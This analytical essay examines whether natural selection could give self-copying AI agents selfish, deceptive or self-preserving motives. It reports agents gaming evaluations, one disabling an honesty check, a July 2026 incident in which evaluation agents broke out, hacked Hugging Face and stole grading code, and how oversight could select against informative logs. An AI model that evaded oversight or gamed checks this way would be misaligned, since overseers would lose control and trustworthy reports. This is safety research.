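Random errors are easy to detect. A program calculates a 256-bit checksum, a number based on the whole description, and compares it with the original value. This check misses random damage only about once in 10⁷⁷ cases. If a lineage made a trillion damaged copies every second for the age of the universe, it would almost certainly never pass one on.

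Identical copies can still cause trouble. *Robot Evolution* compares uncontrolled multiplication to a plague of locusts, in which no single insect is dangerous but the swarm can strip a region of its crops. Error correction also protects only the part of an agent that it checks, and only if the agent cannot alter the check. An agent that rewrites its own code can calculate a new checksum to match.

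*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much can evolve outside the protected part. The experiment used twenty agents that all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model never changed, and the agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions they received before each task. In each of 25 rounds, they had to solve an arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers, and they earned 100 units for any answer.

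In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so an agent had to be right more than 80 percent of the time to make a profit on average. In another, wrong answers cost nothing but every token (a small piece of text that the model writes) cost one unit, so an agent had to use fewer than 100 tokens. Agents started with 1,000 units. When one went bankrupt, a script replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a rewritten version of one from the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral market, the script removed agents and chose parents at random. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each market ten times:

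| Market | Accuracy, first → last round | Tokens per task, first → last round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

In the second market, selection for short answers also made the agents less accurate, because the model calculates better when it writes out its steps. Nobody was selecting for wrong answers, and the agents could not have planned this, because they didn't know the rules, had no memory and received no feedback. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

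The increases in the neutral market were not statistically significant, though they may reflect a tendency of the model to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. Accuracy under token charges fell despite that possible tendency, so selection caused the fall.

A checksum on the model's weights would have found no copying errors at any point. Preventing this evolution would have required freezing the prompts as well as the weights. An agent with memory and tools would need those frozen too, and then it could no longer learn much on the job. Error correction therefore seems better suited to a self-copying factory, which should do the same thing every time, than to a general-purpose AI agent.

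### Legal limits

There is some agreement about what the law should forbid. In March 2024, a group of scientists that included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao signed a nonbinding statement in Beijing saying that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The preamble to the European Union's AI Act mentions models that copy themselves as a risk that deserves attention, but the Act doesn't ban them. Even Maarten Boudry, who thinks that Müller and his co-authors exaggerate the danger, supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild. He reasons in *What Does AI Want?* that everybody knows what self-replicating machinery can do after a few million generations of competition.

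Rana and Singh propose more specific conditions for releasing an agent. It should not be able to acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself unsupervised, and it should pass shutdown tests in conditions unlike those in its training. According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and his co-authors also want licences, audits, and human approval before an agent runs itself on a new computer.

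A ban on release reduces the number of lineages that get started, but it has little effect on R once a lineage is loose. Lowering R requires laws that apply to the people who own the computers. For example, requiring cloud companies to verify their customers or remove unauthorised agents quickly would give copies fewer places to run and less time to reproduce.

Laws also work badly against someone who is careless or hard to identify. A US court convicted Morris in 1990, long after his program had spread. If R is above 1, a few illegal releases may start a lineage that persists, even if almost everybody obeys the law.

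### How a breeder could lose control

In an April 2026 paper in *PNAS*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry describe how the breeder scenario could turn into an ecosystem. They expect selfish behaviour to arise in an ecosystem by default. They write in the abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, that even very simple replicating systems reliably evolve to cheat, exploit, deceive and manipulate.

They argue that farmers select for traits that don't help plants or animals escape, such as larger fruit or more milk, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could help AI systems escape. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, summarises the concern by saying that selection for intelligence will make AI systems more likely to deceive people and escape control. Thousands of years of breeding, by contrast, have made domesticated animals easier to control.

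The next step is deception, which Müller and colleagues argue gives an agent leverage over people, especially if it can also act on its own. The agent could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including replication with heritable variation. Its descendants could then reproduce without the breeder's approval, and the environment would select among them.

People could also lose control of reproduction even if no agent escapes. The paper cites the growing number of open-weight models, which many independent developers modify, merge and pass on. Even if each developer breeds models carefully, nobody controls the whole population.

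Once agents reproduce by themselves, safeguards become part of the environment they adapt to. The authors warn that any imperfect control will select most strongly for traits that help agents escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. They conclude that human control of AI reproduction must be centralised and "absolute and complete".

An imperfect safeguard can still work, although the warning about selection is correct. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts to copy itself and a safeguard blocks 99 percent of them, which gives an R of 0.2. A mutant that gets through 2 percent of the time leaves twice as many copies as the others, so selection strongly favors a trait that would be useless without the safeguard. But the mutant's R is only 0.4, so its lineage dies out too. A variant would have to get through more than 5 percent of the time to persist.

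A strict safeguard also gives such a variant fewer chances to appear. An escaped copy leaves an average of R/(1 − R) descendants before its lineage ends, which is 0.25 if R is 0.2 and 9 if R is 0.9. A safeguard that barely works therefore allows 36 times as many opportunities for an escape mutation. Antibiotics are a hard case because an infection can contain billions of bacteria, some of them already resistant.

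"Absolute and complete" control is therefore stricter than the arithmetic requires, but it is a reasonable aim when nobody knows the value of R. Agents that redesign themselves could also raise their success rate from 1 percent to 5 percent in a single step, while bacteria might need several mutations.

According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and his co-authors regard catastrophe as less likely in the breeder scenario than in an ecosystem, and they acknowledge in the April paper that people still maintain the systems AI runs on. They also say that known agents were not capable of full self-replication.

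### Boudry's reply and the authors' answer

Boudry argued in Quillette in May 2026, and then in a *PNAS* commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, that today's AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. People decide which systems to build, copy and discard, and they can select for obedience. He and Friederich had earlier used the same comparison with domestication to answer the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. Boudry accepts that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but thinks that Müller and his co-authors overstate how close it is.

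Boudry accepts the point in Müller and colleagues' July reply that breeders can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, which involves some risk. But he points out that dog breeders did the same for millennia without knowing any genetics. This is good evidence that breeding doesn't require understanding. However, dog breeders could also decide which dogs mated and see every puppy, so the history of dogs supports Boudry only for AI systems whose copying people control about as well.

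They also disagree about deception. Boudry defines deception in biology as giving false information that helps the giver survive or reproduce. He argues that a deployed language model only appears to deceive, because its spread does not depend on whether anyone believes it. This may be true of a single chatbot conversation, but it is less convincing for systems that copy agents according to their scores. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114, for example, became a likely parent by disabling the honesty check it was supposed to pass.

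In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment", a reference to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for hundreds of millions of years, while no AI system has such a history. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant that all conceivable routes to new diseases of animal origin were known before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained them. Boudry doubts that anyone knew all the routes, and he expects it to be just as hard to predict which feral AIs would cause trouble. He is probably right about this, but that difficulty strengthens the case for preventing uncontrolled replication.

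The two sides also weigh uncertainty differently. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, as formulated in the 1992 Rio Declaration, and want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion. Boudry replies that precaution can also cause harm, and that opposition to nuclear power, for example, has led to many deaths from air pollution. He takes seriously a narrower principle for catastrophic and irreversible risks. He also supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the practical difference between the two sides is smaller than it might seem from this argument.

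If some AIs did go feral, Boudry would expect a lasting contest, as with computer viruses. He notes that parasites almost never wipe out their host populations and that viruses often become less lethal over time. One of his readers doubted that feral software could hide for long, since every processor has an owner who wants it for something else. Boudry largely agreed, though he thought some might escape notice and steal computing power. Vigilant owners are an obstacle because they shorten the time each copy lasts. Whether they can keep R below 1 depends on the agents' abilities as well as the owners'.

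Domesticated organisms can also go feral. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, says that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in nature, but that many have established themselves there. Another of Boudry's readers observed that feral dogs keep many of the traits that people bred into them, such as a tendency to lick people rather than bite them. AI that escaped might similarly start out docile, but how long it stayed that way would depend on which traits helped it spread.

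Boudry thinks natural selection could give AI systems drives of their own after "millions of rounds of selection and reproduction". A million rounds would take 114 years at one hour each, or almost two years at one minute each. It is unclear why so many would be needed. The accuracy of the agents in the market experiment fell from 37 to 10 percent within 25 rounds, although writing shorter answers is a much simpler change than acquiring a drive for self-preservation.

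### Self-replication tests and the July 2026 incident

In their July reply, Müller and colleagues wrote that current AI systems had already replicated themselves. They cited *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan and colleagues, 2025), which reported that 11 of 32 systems could do so, including one with only 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer. Sometimes a system copied itself without an explicit instruction. Müller and colleagues also cited *Language models can autonomously hack and self-replicate* (Air and colleagues, 2026), in which models broke into other computers and copied themselves there.

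This seems to contradict the April paper's statement that known agents could not fully replicate, but "full" replication may include more than making a working copy. A lineage also has to keep finding computers, pay for them or take them over, and stay on them while people try to remove it.

RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, separately tests the abilities an AI model would need to replicate itself. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining resources, obtaining a model's weights, installing a copy and keeping it running. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of success within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but models have improved a great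 deal since.

Small improvements in several abilities can make a large difference to R. In an invented example, replication has four steps, each succeeds half the time, and a copy gets ten tries before somebody deletes it. R is then 10 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.6. If each step succeeds 60 percent of the time, R is about 1.3. This suggests that steady progress on tests like these could raise R above 1 rather suddenly. The tests cannot measure R itself, because it also depends on how quickly people outside the laboratory find and remove the copies.

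The most serious recent failure of containment did not require self-replication. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

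According to an OpenAI statement that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (2026), five agents also got into OpenAI's own research computers on 19 July. They built on other agents' work, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

One reader of *What Does AI Want?* took the incident as evidence against Boudry and described the agents' behaviour as "functional self-preservation and replication strategies". But spreading activity across many computers is different from producing offspring that inherit changes. Rana and Singh's five signs of an evolutionary loop make it easier to compare the incident with the experiments:

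| Sign | Market experiment | Self-replication tests | July 2026 incident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New copies | A script made them | Agents made them in some tests | OpenAI started the agents |
| Inheritance | System prompts | The model and its code | Agents used one another's messages and work |
| Variation | A language model rewrote the prompts | Not tested | Agents could change their methods |
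| Selection | Bankruptcy | Not tested | No sign that successful agents left more copies |
| Access to the outside | A tool for submitting answers | Test computers | Hugging Face and OpenAI's research computers |

None of the three shows all five signs outside human control. The market had a complete evolutionary loop, but Pilgrim and colleagues ran the copying and could have stopped it at any time. In the replication tests, agents made copies, but the researchers did not follow lineages to see whether inherited differences affected their success. Cadotte thinks such evidence is needed before anyone can say that deployed agents are evolving by themselves.

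The July incident most resembles evolution in what the agents passed to one another. A method that works can spread among agents through messages even if none of them reproduces, as ideas do among people. This may be selection among methods, and it can be fast because no one has to start a new agent. The spread would stop if OpenAI shut down all the agents and deleted their messages, provided nothing had survived elsewhere.

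The incident gives Boudry's claim about domestication only limited support. People had started every agent, as far as these findings show, but they had not kept the agents isolated or the grading code secure. In a system that bred its best scorers, agents with access to that code could influence which of them reproduced.

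## What motives natural selection gives to agents

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had not evolved, so whatever goals they had came from their training and their task. If agents came from a lineage that had copied itself for thousands of generations, all of their ancestors would have reproduced, and the agents would tend to inherit the motives that helped their ancestors do so.

### Stand-ins for reproduction

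Selection affects motives only through behaviour. Suppose one type of program tries to copy itself, while another only tries to collect processor time and copies itself automatically whenever it has enough. As long as processor time always leads to copies, both types make the same number of copies and neither displaces the other.

Animals mostly resemble the second type. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) calls the mechanisms that guide them "vicarious selectors", a term from Donald Campbell, who studied knowledge as a product of evolution. An animal spits out a bitter berry without knowing that it may be poisonous. Animals that swallowed such berries left fewer offspring, so animals evolved to reject the taste before the poison can harm them. Mechanisms that evolved later let animals avoid harm further in advance. Pain makes an animal pull back from a thorn, and an animal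 that can imagine the pain avoids the bush.

Heylighen emphasises that these mechanisms don't add up to a single measure of fitness. They respond to different things and often conflict, for example when a hungry person also wants to lose weight. But they save a great deal of calculation, because an animal that had to estimate how each berry would affect the number of its grandchildren would starve before it finished.

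Goals that stand in for reproduction become unreliable when the environment changes, as obesity and birth control show in the human case that Ecoffet and colleagues discuss. This case is fairly good support for the prediction that evolved artificial agents will pursue whatever has led to copies of themselves, and will continue for a while after it stops doing so.

Knowing that agents evolved by natural selection isn't enough to predict what they will want. Hunger suits a body that burns food. For a program, the nearest equivalent might be a desire for processor time, money to rent servers or a high score, depending on what limited its ancestors' reproduction.

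The human case is also weak evidence about how long the mismatch would last. Reliable contraception has been common for only two or three generations, so selection has had almost no time to respond. Suppose that after a similar change, agents that pursue the old stand-in for offspring leave 1.5 offspring each, while the 1 percent that pursue offspring directly leave 2. The ratio of the second group to the first grows by a third each generation, so the second group makes up half the population after 16 generations. That would take 400 years at the human pace, but 16 hours if a generation lasts an hour. An experimenter who wants agents to outgrow the incentives of the search that made them would therefore have to stop or change the selection soon after that happens.

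The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks expects that agents able to edit their own values would eventually value fitness itself, because agents that valued anything else would lose out. This seems too strong, because calculation uses up resources in software too. A program that valued well-chosen stand-ins for fitness could therefore outcompete one that tried to work out how each action affects its descendants. Fast evolution may just replace outdated stand-ins sooner, rather than produce agents that value fitness itself.

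### Hendrycks's argument for selfish AI

In 2023, Hendrycks made a detailed case that natural selection will favour selfish AI. His argument, which Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, set out before criticising it, has roughly these steps:

1. There will be many AI agents, and they will differ from one another.
2. New agents will resemble earlier ones, because developers and other agents copy, modify and imitate them.
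3. Some kinds of agents will spread more than others, so natural selection will act on AI.
4. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour, and the known exceptions won't cover how AI treats people.
5. Competition between companies and between countries will make this selection strong and weaken the safety measures that oppose it.
6. The most influential AI agents will therefore tend to be selfish.

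Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. For example, a careful company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a careless one tells its agent not to get caught. The careless company's agent has more options, so it will probably earn more, and competitors will copy it.

Hendrycks's argument depends on the claim that selection among agents usually produces selfish motives. The premises about variation, inheritance and differences in fitness are easy to accept, but they don't establish this claim. They are also true of aircraft, which come in many designs, descend from earlier designs and sell in different numbers. Hendrycks would answer, fairly, that aircraft are not agents and can't act on selfish motives, but selection among agents need not produce such motives either.

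The claim that natural selection produces selfish agents is true by definition if "selfish" describes any trait that spreads its own information. By that definition, the floppy ears of a cocker spaniel are selfish, because people who like them have bred more dogs that have them. Boudry and Friederich use this example to show that "selfish" genes can produce a gentle dog. The more important claim is that selection tends to produce agents that harm others, or at least refuse to help them, when this is to their own advantage, and biologists have a rule for when selection does this.

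### When selection favours helping

According to a rule that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, a tendency to help spreads if

r·b > c

where c is what the helper loses in reproduction, b is what the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is to share the helper's genes than a random member of the population is.

Suppose that agents normally leave 10 offspring, and that a helper gives up one of them so that its partner can have three more. Helpers make up a share p of the population. Each agent's partner is a copy of itself with probability r and otherwise a random agent. On average, a helper then leaves

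10 − 1 + 3·(r + (1 − r)·p)

offspring, and a non-helper leaves 10 + 3·(1 − r)·p. The difference is 3r − 1, so helping spreads if r is greater than one third. Full siblings have an r of 0.5, which gives helpers an advantage of half an offspring. Cousins have an r of 0.125, and helpers fall behind by about 0.6. If everyone helped, everyone would leave 12 offspring instead of 10, but among cousins or strangers the helpers die out anyway.

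Exact copies of a program have a relatedness (r) of 1 in a varied population, so help between them spreads whenever it benefits the recipient more than it harms the helper. The information that relatives share can be learned as well as genetic. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* reports that robots can evolve to give up some of their own chances of survival to help robots with which they share learned information. People and programs have no heritable code in common, so kin selection doesn't favour programs that help people. Lo and Zhao's model explores whether selection could favour such help when programs depend on people.

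Field tests of the rule are rare because costs and benefits are hard to measure in the wild. Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014), in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, found hardly any such tests for vertebrates that help raise others' young. In their own study, helping lowered the helpers' survival.

In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) avoided this difficulty by setting the costs and benefits themselves. They simulated groups of eight robots that pushed food items to a white wall. Each robot had a neural network with 33 heritable connection weights. One output determined whether the robot kept the reward for an item, worth c, or gave it up so that the other seven could divide a reward worth b. The more reward a robot received over ten one-minute trials, the more likely it was to pass on its genes.

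Waibel and colleagues controlled relatedness by putting clones in the groups. A group of eight clones has an average relatedness of 1, a group of seven clones and one unrelated robot has 0.75, and a group of eight unrelated robots has 0. They combined five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit. For each of the 25 combinations, they evolved 20 populations of 1,600 robots for 500 generations.

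The robots started with random genes and shared about half of their food. Sharing then became almost universal wherever r was greater than c/b, and almost disappeared wherever r was smaller. For example, robots with a relatedness of 0.75 shared when the cost was a quarter of the benefit, while robots with a relatedness of 0.25 didn't share when the cost was three quarters of it. Unrelated robots kept nearly everything even when the cost was only a hundredth of the benefit to others. When r equalled c/b, selection was neutral and populations drifted in different directions.

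This is strong evidence for the rule, partly because the experiment violated some of its assumptions. Hamilton assumed weak selection, but in follow-up tests more than 40 percent of single mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by over a quarter. The rule still predicted the outcome in every combination. However, the robots could not return favours because they could not remember past encounters, and the researchers made sure that the benefits simply added up.

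Cooperation evolves more easily when it benefits both sides. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an earlier experiment in which robots evolved to push heavy tokens together when there was nothing else to collect. According to *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, a heavy token earned a point for every robot in the group, while a small one earned a point only for the robot that pushed it. When both kinds were available, unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens and related robots the heavy ones.

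Robots can even evolve to avoid helping partners that aren't kin. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes ten runs in which robots had random partners and ten in which they were paired with clones. The clones evolved to help each other often. The robots with random partners became good foragers but helped less than they would have by accident, perhaps partly because collisions with other robots put them at a disadvantage.

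Hendrycks is right that selection doesn't favour sacrifices for unrelated agents without some return. But "selfish" poorly describes how copies of the same agent treat one another, since they may make great sacrifices for each other. People might find agents that cooperate this well harder to deal with than agents that also compete among themselves.

### How robots evolved to hide food

Agents can also harm their competitors by withholding information. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, simulated 100 groups of ten robots in an arena. Food and poison stood near opposite corners and both gave off red light, so a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Robots gained a point for every unit of time near the food and lost one for every unit near the poison. They could also switch on a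 blue light that the others could see.

Mitri and colleagues evolved 20 separate lines of robots for 500 generations. Emitting light carried no penalty, but only eight robots could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away when crowded. After each generation, the best 20 percent of all robots became the parents of the next. Their offspring were placed in groups at random, so group members were not close relatives.

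At first the robots flashed at random. As they got better at finding food and staying there, more of the flashes came from near the food, and other robots evolved to follow the light. The information in the light peaked in generation 16. Selection then favoured robots that went dark near the food, and the information fell sharply over the next 30 generations. In a comparison experiment, the researchers forced the robots to flash at random, and the light became more and more informative instead.

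The robots never completely stopped lighting up near food. In the last ten generations, 61.5 percent never did so, but 11.2 percent did so more than half the time. As the light became less informative, fewer robots followed it, so a robot lost less by lighting up near food. Eventually selection against lighting up was so weak that it only offset new mutations. When Mitri and colleagues cut the mutation rate to a hundredth of its original value halfway through the experiment, the robots lit up near food a third less often.

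These robots had only 33 genes, so they can't have had any idea what other robots knew. *After 150 years of watching* warns against reading too much into similar experiments, since behaviour that functions as deception can evolve in very simple systems. It suggests comparing how complex the deception is and how many situations it works in.

The same mechanism could affect oversight. Overseers who stop agents from reproducing because of something in their logs select against leaving that information there, much as the robots did when they followed the light. The more strictly the overseers act on a signal, the stronger the selection against producing it. A signal that they record but don't act on should stay informative for longer, but then they can't use it to remove bad variants.

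### Who does the selecting

Boudry and Friederich accept that natural selection in the wild tends to produce selfish creatures, but they object that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". Lewontin's conditions cover any selection, including dog breeding, while the evidence for selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses the parents. Aggression lowers a dog's fitness when breeders want obedience and raises it when they want fighting dogs. Domesticated AI could likewise be dangerous if, for example, an army selected AI weapons for viciousness.

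Boudry and Friederich also use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian in several respects. Developers borrow ideas from competitors' systems, so lineages mix, and they often make large planned changes instead of accumulating small ones. But Boudry and Friederich think it matters most that people with some foresight decide what to keep.

Hendrycks anticipated this reply, arguing that companies have less choice than it seems because they have to select whatever keeps them competitive. Boudry and Friederich answer with aviation, which became much safer while airlines competed. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, exposed security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. They make a similar case for nuclear power. These examples show that competition need not make products more dangerous. But passengers learn about crashes and can choose another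 airline, whereas an AI agent may harm people who never bought it, or cause harm that nobody traces to it. Market selection is likely to favour safety only where the seller also suffers from the harm.

Regulation can create such costs. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has many more uses and even its designers don't fully understand it. They add that breeders didn't fully understand what they were breeding either, and sometimes produced poisonous potatoes.

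Boudry and Friederich also discuss agents that pretend to be docile in order to pass selection. They consider it circular to explain selfishness by deception, because an agent that hides selfish motives must already have them. This is a good objection to explanations that start with a scheming agent, but it doesn't apply to concealment that evolves without intention. Mitri's robots evolved to hide food although they weren't capable of wanting to, and Ofria's programs passed his test by not copying themselves during it. They also doubt that a harmful tendency could build up over many generations without the designers noticing, but in Ofria's case one did build up for a while before he noticed it.

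Boudry and Friederich largely agree with Hendrycks about AI that reproduces without supervision, and they think it might resist being switched off. But they suggest that very intelligent AI would plan its own evolution instead of leaving it to a blind process. A single system that controlled all reproduction might do this, but if thousands of agents each design their own offspring, some designs will still leave more copies than others, whatever the designers intended. To end selection, the agents would also have to agree on limits and enforce them.

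### AI selected for usefulness

Heylighen is more optimistic than Boudry and Friederich, and concludes that we need not worry about AI wanting to dominate or exterminate people. In his view, an organism has values because it must constantly maintain itself or die, and because its ancestors competed for resources. A language model has no such history. If the power fails, it stops, and the data centre's staff deal with the problem. People keep the models that satisfy them, which pushes AI toward usefulness and even flattery.

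Heylighen has a good case that today's language models have not evolved a drive for dominance, since nothing in their history resembles competition for rank among social animals. They can still do harm without such a drive, and he mentions people whose delusions or suicidal thoughts got worse because a chatbot encouraged them.

Those cases also show that "useful" is an imprecise word for what gets selected, because users reward what pleases them and developers reward what scores well. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent 114, for example, got a perfect score for honesty by disabling the check. It is safer to say that developers select AI that gets high scores, whether from people or automated tests.

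Heylighen's argument also describes where current models came from, but we can infer little from this about what their descendants would become in an ecosystem. Ray's ancestral program in Tierra did not use its neighbours' code, but a single flipped bit was enough to produce a descendant that did. If some agents began to pay for their own servers or move before a shutdown, they would tend to leave more copies than agents that stopped. Agents that earned money by working for people would still need to be useful, but an agent might also survive by stealing computing power.

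Language models may also have picked up some human motives from text. Heylighen thinks this mostly helps, because authors usually condemn crimes and a model learns to treat them as implausible. But people also write about ambition, revenge and fear of death. A model could learn to imitate these even if its ancestors never competed for anything, and selection could then act on the imitation.

### Motives that come from planning

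An agent may protect itself or seek resources even if its lineage never evolved drives to do so. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that almost any sufficiently advanced system with goals will have tendencies like these unless its designers counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), a talk on the paper, gives the example of a robot that wants only to play chess. The robot can't play if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More computing power would help it play better, so it also has a reason to acquire some, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid harming others in the process.

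The robot also has a reason to protect its goal. If someone changed the goal to checkers, the robot would stop playing chess and so do badly by its present goal. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt a desire for revenge and let others know about it, to deter them from attacking.

Researchers often call this argument instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, or instruments. These aims resemble the drives of evolved animals, but they have a different source, and agents that have them would behave differently in several ways:

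| | Drive from selection | Aim from planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it requires | Generations of copying, but no foresight | Foresight, but no ancestors |
| When it stops | It can persist after it has become useless | When it no longer serves the goal |
| Effect on goals | Goals change if other goals leave more copies | The agent tries to keep its present goal |
| Weaknesses it exploits | Those that variants happen to find | Also those that nobody has used yet |

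A chess robot that only wanted good chess to continue might accept being switched off if it expected a better player to replace it. An agent with an evolved fear of shutdown might resist even then. Controlling reproduction can prevent new drives from evolving, but it does not remove a planner's reasons for protecting itself.

Heylighen rejects instrumental convergence too. His main reason is the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which of countless possible consequences matter. A chess game with about 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns has some 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, and the real world offers far more possibilities. An agent that tried to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would never finish listing them. Intelligent agents therefore need many values that draw their attention to what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks these values would also prevent the single-minded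 pursuit of power.

No agent can check every possibility, but chess is a bad example for his conclusion. Chess programs have a single fixed goal and beat every human, although they examine only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. They use rough rules, such as valuing extra pieces because these help in almost any position. Money, computing power and continued operation are likewise useful in almost any situation. An agent that can't foresee its obstacles has more reason to collect resources that would help with most of them.

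Heylighen's point about competing values is stronger. An agent that also cares about honesty, other people's property and its instructions might never pursue resources very far. Omohundro's argument shows that agents have a reason to seek resources, but other reasons can outweigh it. How often they would is an empirical question. The break-in at Hugging Face, which happened without any evolved drive, is some evidence that they don't always outweigh it.

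### Motives in the breeder and ecosystem scenarios

When people choose which agents reproduce, selection supports different motives than it does in an open environment. This is roughly how strong the case for each motive is, leaving aside any aims that come from planning:

| Motive | Breeder scenario | Ecosystem scenario |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Getting a high score | Strong | Weak, unless scores affect copying |
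| Gathering what copies need | Weak, unless it raises the score | Strong |
| Helping close copies | Weak, unless it raises their scores | Strong if copies often meet |
| Hiding costly information | Strong if the test has gaps | Strong if others act on the information |
| Preserving the individual agent | Weak | Moderate |
| Dominating others | Weak, unless the breeder wants it | Uncertain |

Self-preservation gets only a moderate rating in an ecosystem because software is easy to copy. An animal that dies young loses all its potential offspring. A program with a thousand identical copies loses very little if one of them stops, and by Hamilton's rule it should accept deletion to save more than one other copy. Selection would favour protecting the lineage, so an agent that readily let people switch it off might still belong to a lineage that was very hard to remove.

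The case that natural selection favors dominance is weaker than Hendrycks and his critics tend to assume when they discuss evolution in the wild. Animals that live in groups often fight over rank because the winners eat first. Programs that compete for computing power might do better by hiding, copying themselves faster or finding machines that nobody else is using. Tierra's parasites spread without dominating other programs, and they relied on their hosts to survive. Whether evolved agents would try to control others probably depends on whether control gets them more resources than these alternatives do.

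Planning could also lead agents to protect themselves and seek resources in either scenario. A breeder who selects for the ability to complete long tasks also selects for planning, and may get agents that guard their own operation even though the breeder never directly rewarded this. In an ecosystem, planning and selection would reinforce each other. An agent might first protect its servers because its current task requires them. If agents that do this leave more copies, later generations could come to value the servers for their own sake.

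## When agents that depend on humans would evolve to benefit them

For now, people build, power and repair the servers that an evolved agent might come to value. Samuel Butler guessed that this kind of dependence would make machines treat people kindly, and Lo and Zhao tested the guess in a mathematical model in November 2026. They found that selection can favour agents that help people, even when helping itself reduces the number of copies they make. But dependence alone isn't enough, because people also have to treat the agents that help them better than the ones that don't. Even then, selection often favours only a small amount of helping.

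### Helping people as insurance

Copies of a program share the same code and often the same data centres, so one fault or attack can hit all of them. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) illustrate why shared risk matters with an example. In 80 percent of generations, the environment rewards copies that finish their task, and in the other 20 percent it rewards copies that follow a rule of conduct instead. Copies that take the rewarded action leave, say, two offspring each, and the others leave none.

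A copy that always chooses the task succeeds 80 percent of the time, which is the best a single copy can do. But a lineage in which every copy does this dies out the first time conduct matters, and it has only an 11 percent chance of lasting ten generations. If 80 percent of a lineage's copies choose the task and 20 percent choose conduct, the lineage multiplies its numbers by 1.6 in most generations and by 0.4 in the rest. In the long run, it grows by about 21 percent per generation, although its copies succeed only 68 percent of the time.

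Lo and Zhao apply the same logic to helping people. They define an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a standard model, and a generation as one cycle of training and deployment. Each copy either uses a share c of its resources to help people, which Lo and Zhao call "alignment", or uses all of them to replicate itself. A lineage passes on f, the share of its copies that help.

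With probability p, a generation brings a shock that hits every copy. People then restore each helper with probability s and each self-directed copy with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they target their support. Human restoration adds h_H offspring to a copy that receives it, and the lineage's own repairs add h_A offspring to every copy. If m is what a self-directed copy leaves in a normal generation, the averages are:

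| | Normal generation | Shock |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helping copy | m(1 − c) | s·h_H + h_A |
| Self-directed copy | m | (1 − s)·h_H + h_A |

Suppose that p is 0.02, c is 0.10, m is 1.5 and h_H is 1, that people target perfectly, and that the lineage cannot repair itself. A self-directed copy then leaves 1.47 offspring on average, and a helper leaves 1.34. But a lineage without helpers disappears in the first shock, and the chance of going 100 generations without one is 13 percent. A lineage in which everyone helps survives but gives up 10 percent of its growth in every normal generation. A lineage grows fastest when 20 percent of its copies help. It then gives up 2 percent of its growth in normal generations and keeps a fifth of its copies in a shock.

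### How much helping selection favours

The average growth of a lineage is p times the logarithm of its growth in a shock, plus 1 − p times the logarithm of its growth in a normal generation. The share of helpers that makes this as large as possible is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r

where r = 2s − 1 is how much more likely people are to restore a helper than a self-directed copy. If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, f* is 0 or 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The second is what self-directed copies get without paying, because people restore some of them by mistake, and the third is what the lineage can do for itself.

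With p at 0.02 and c at 0.10, selection favours these shares of helpers:

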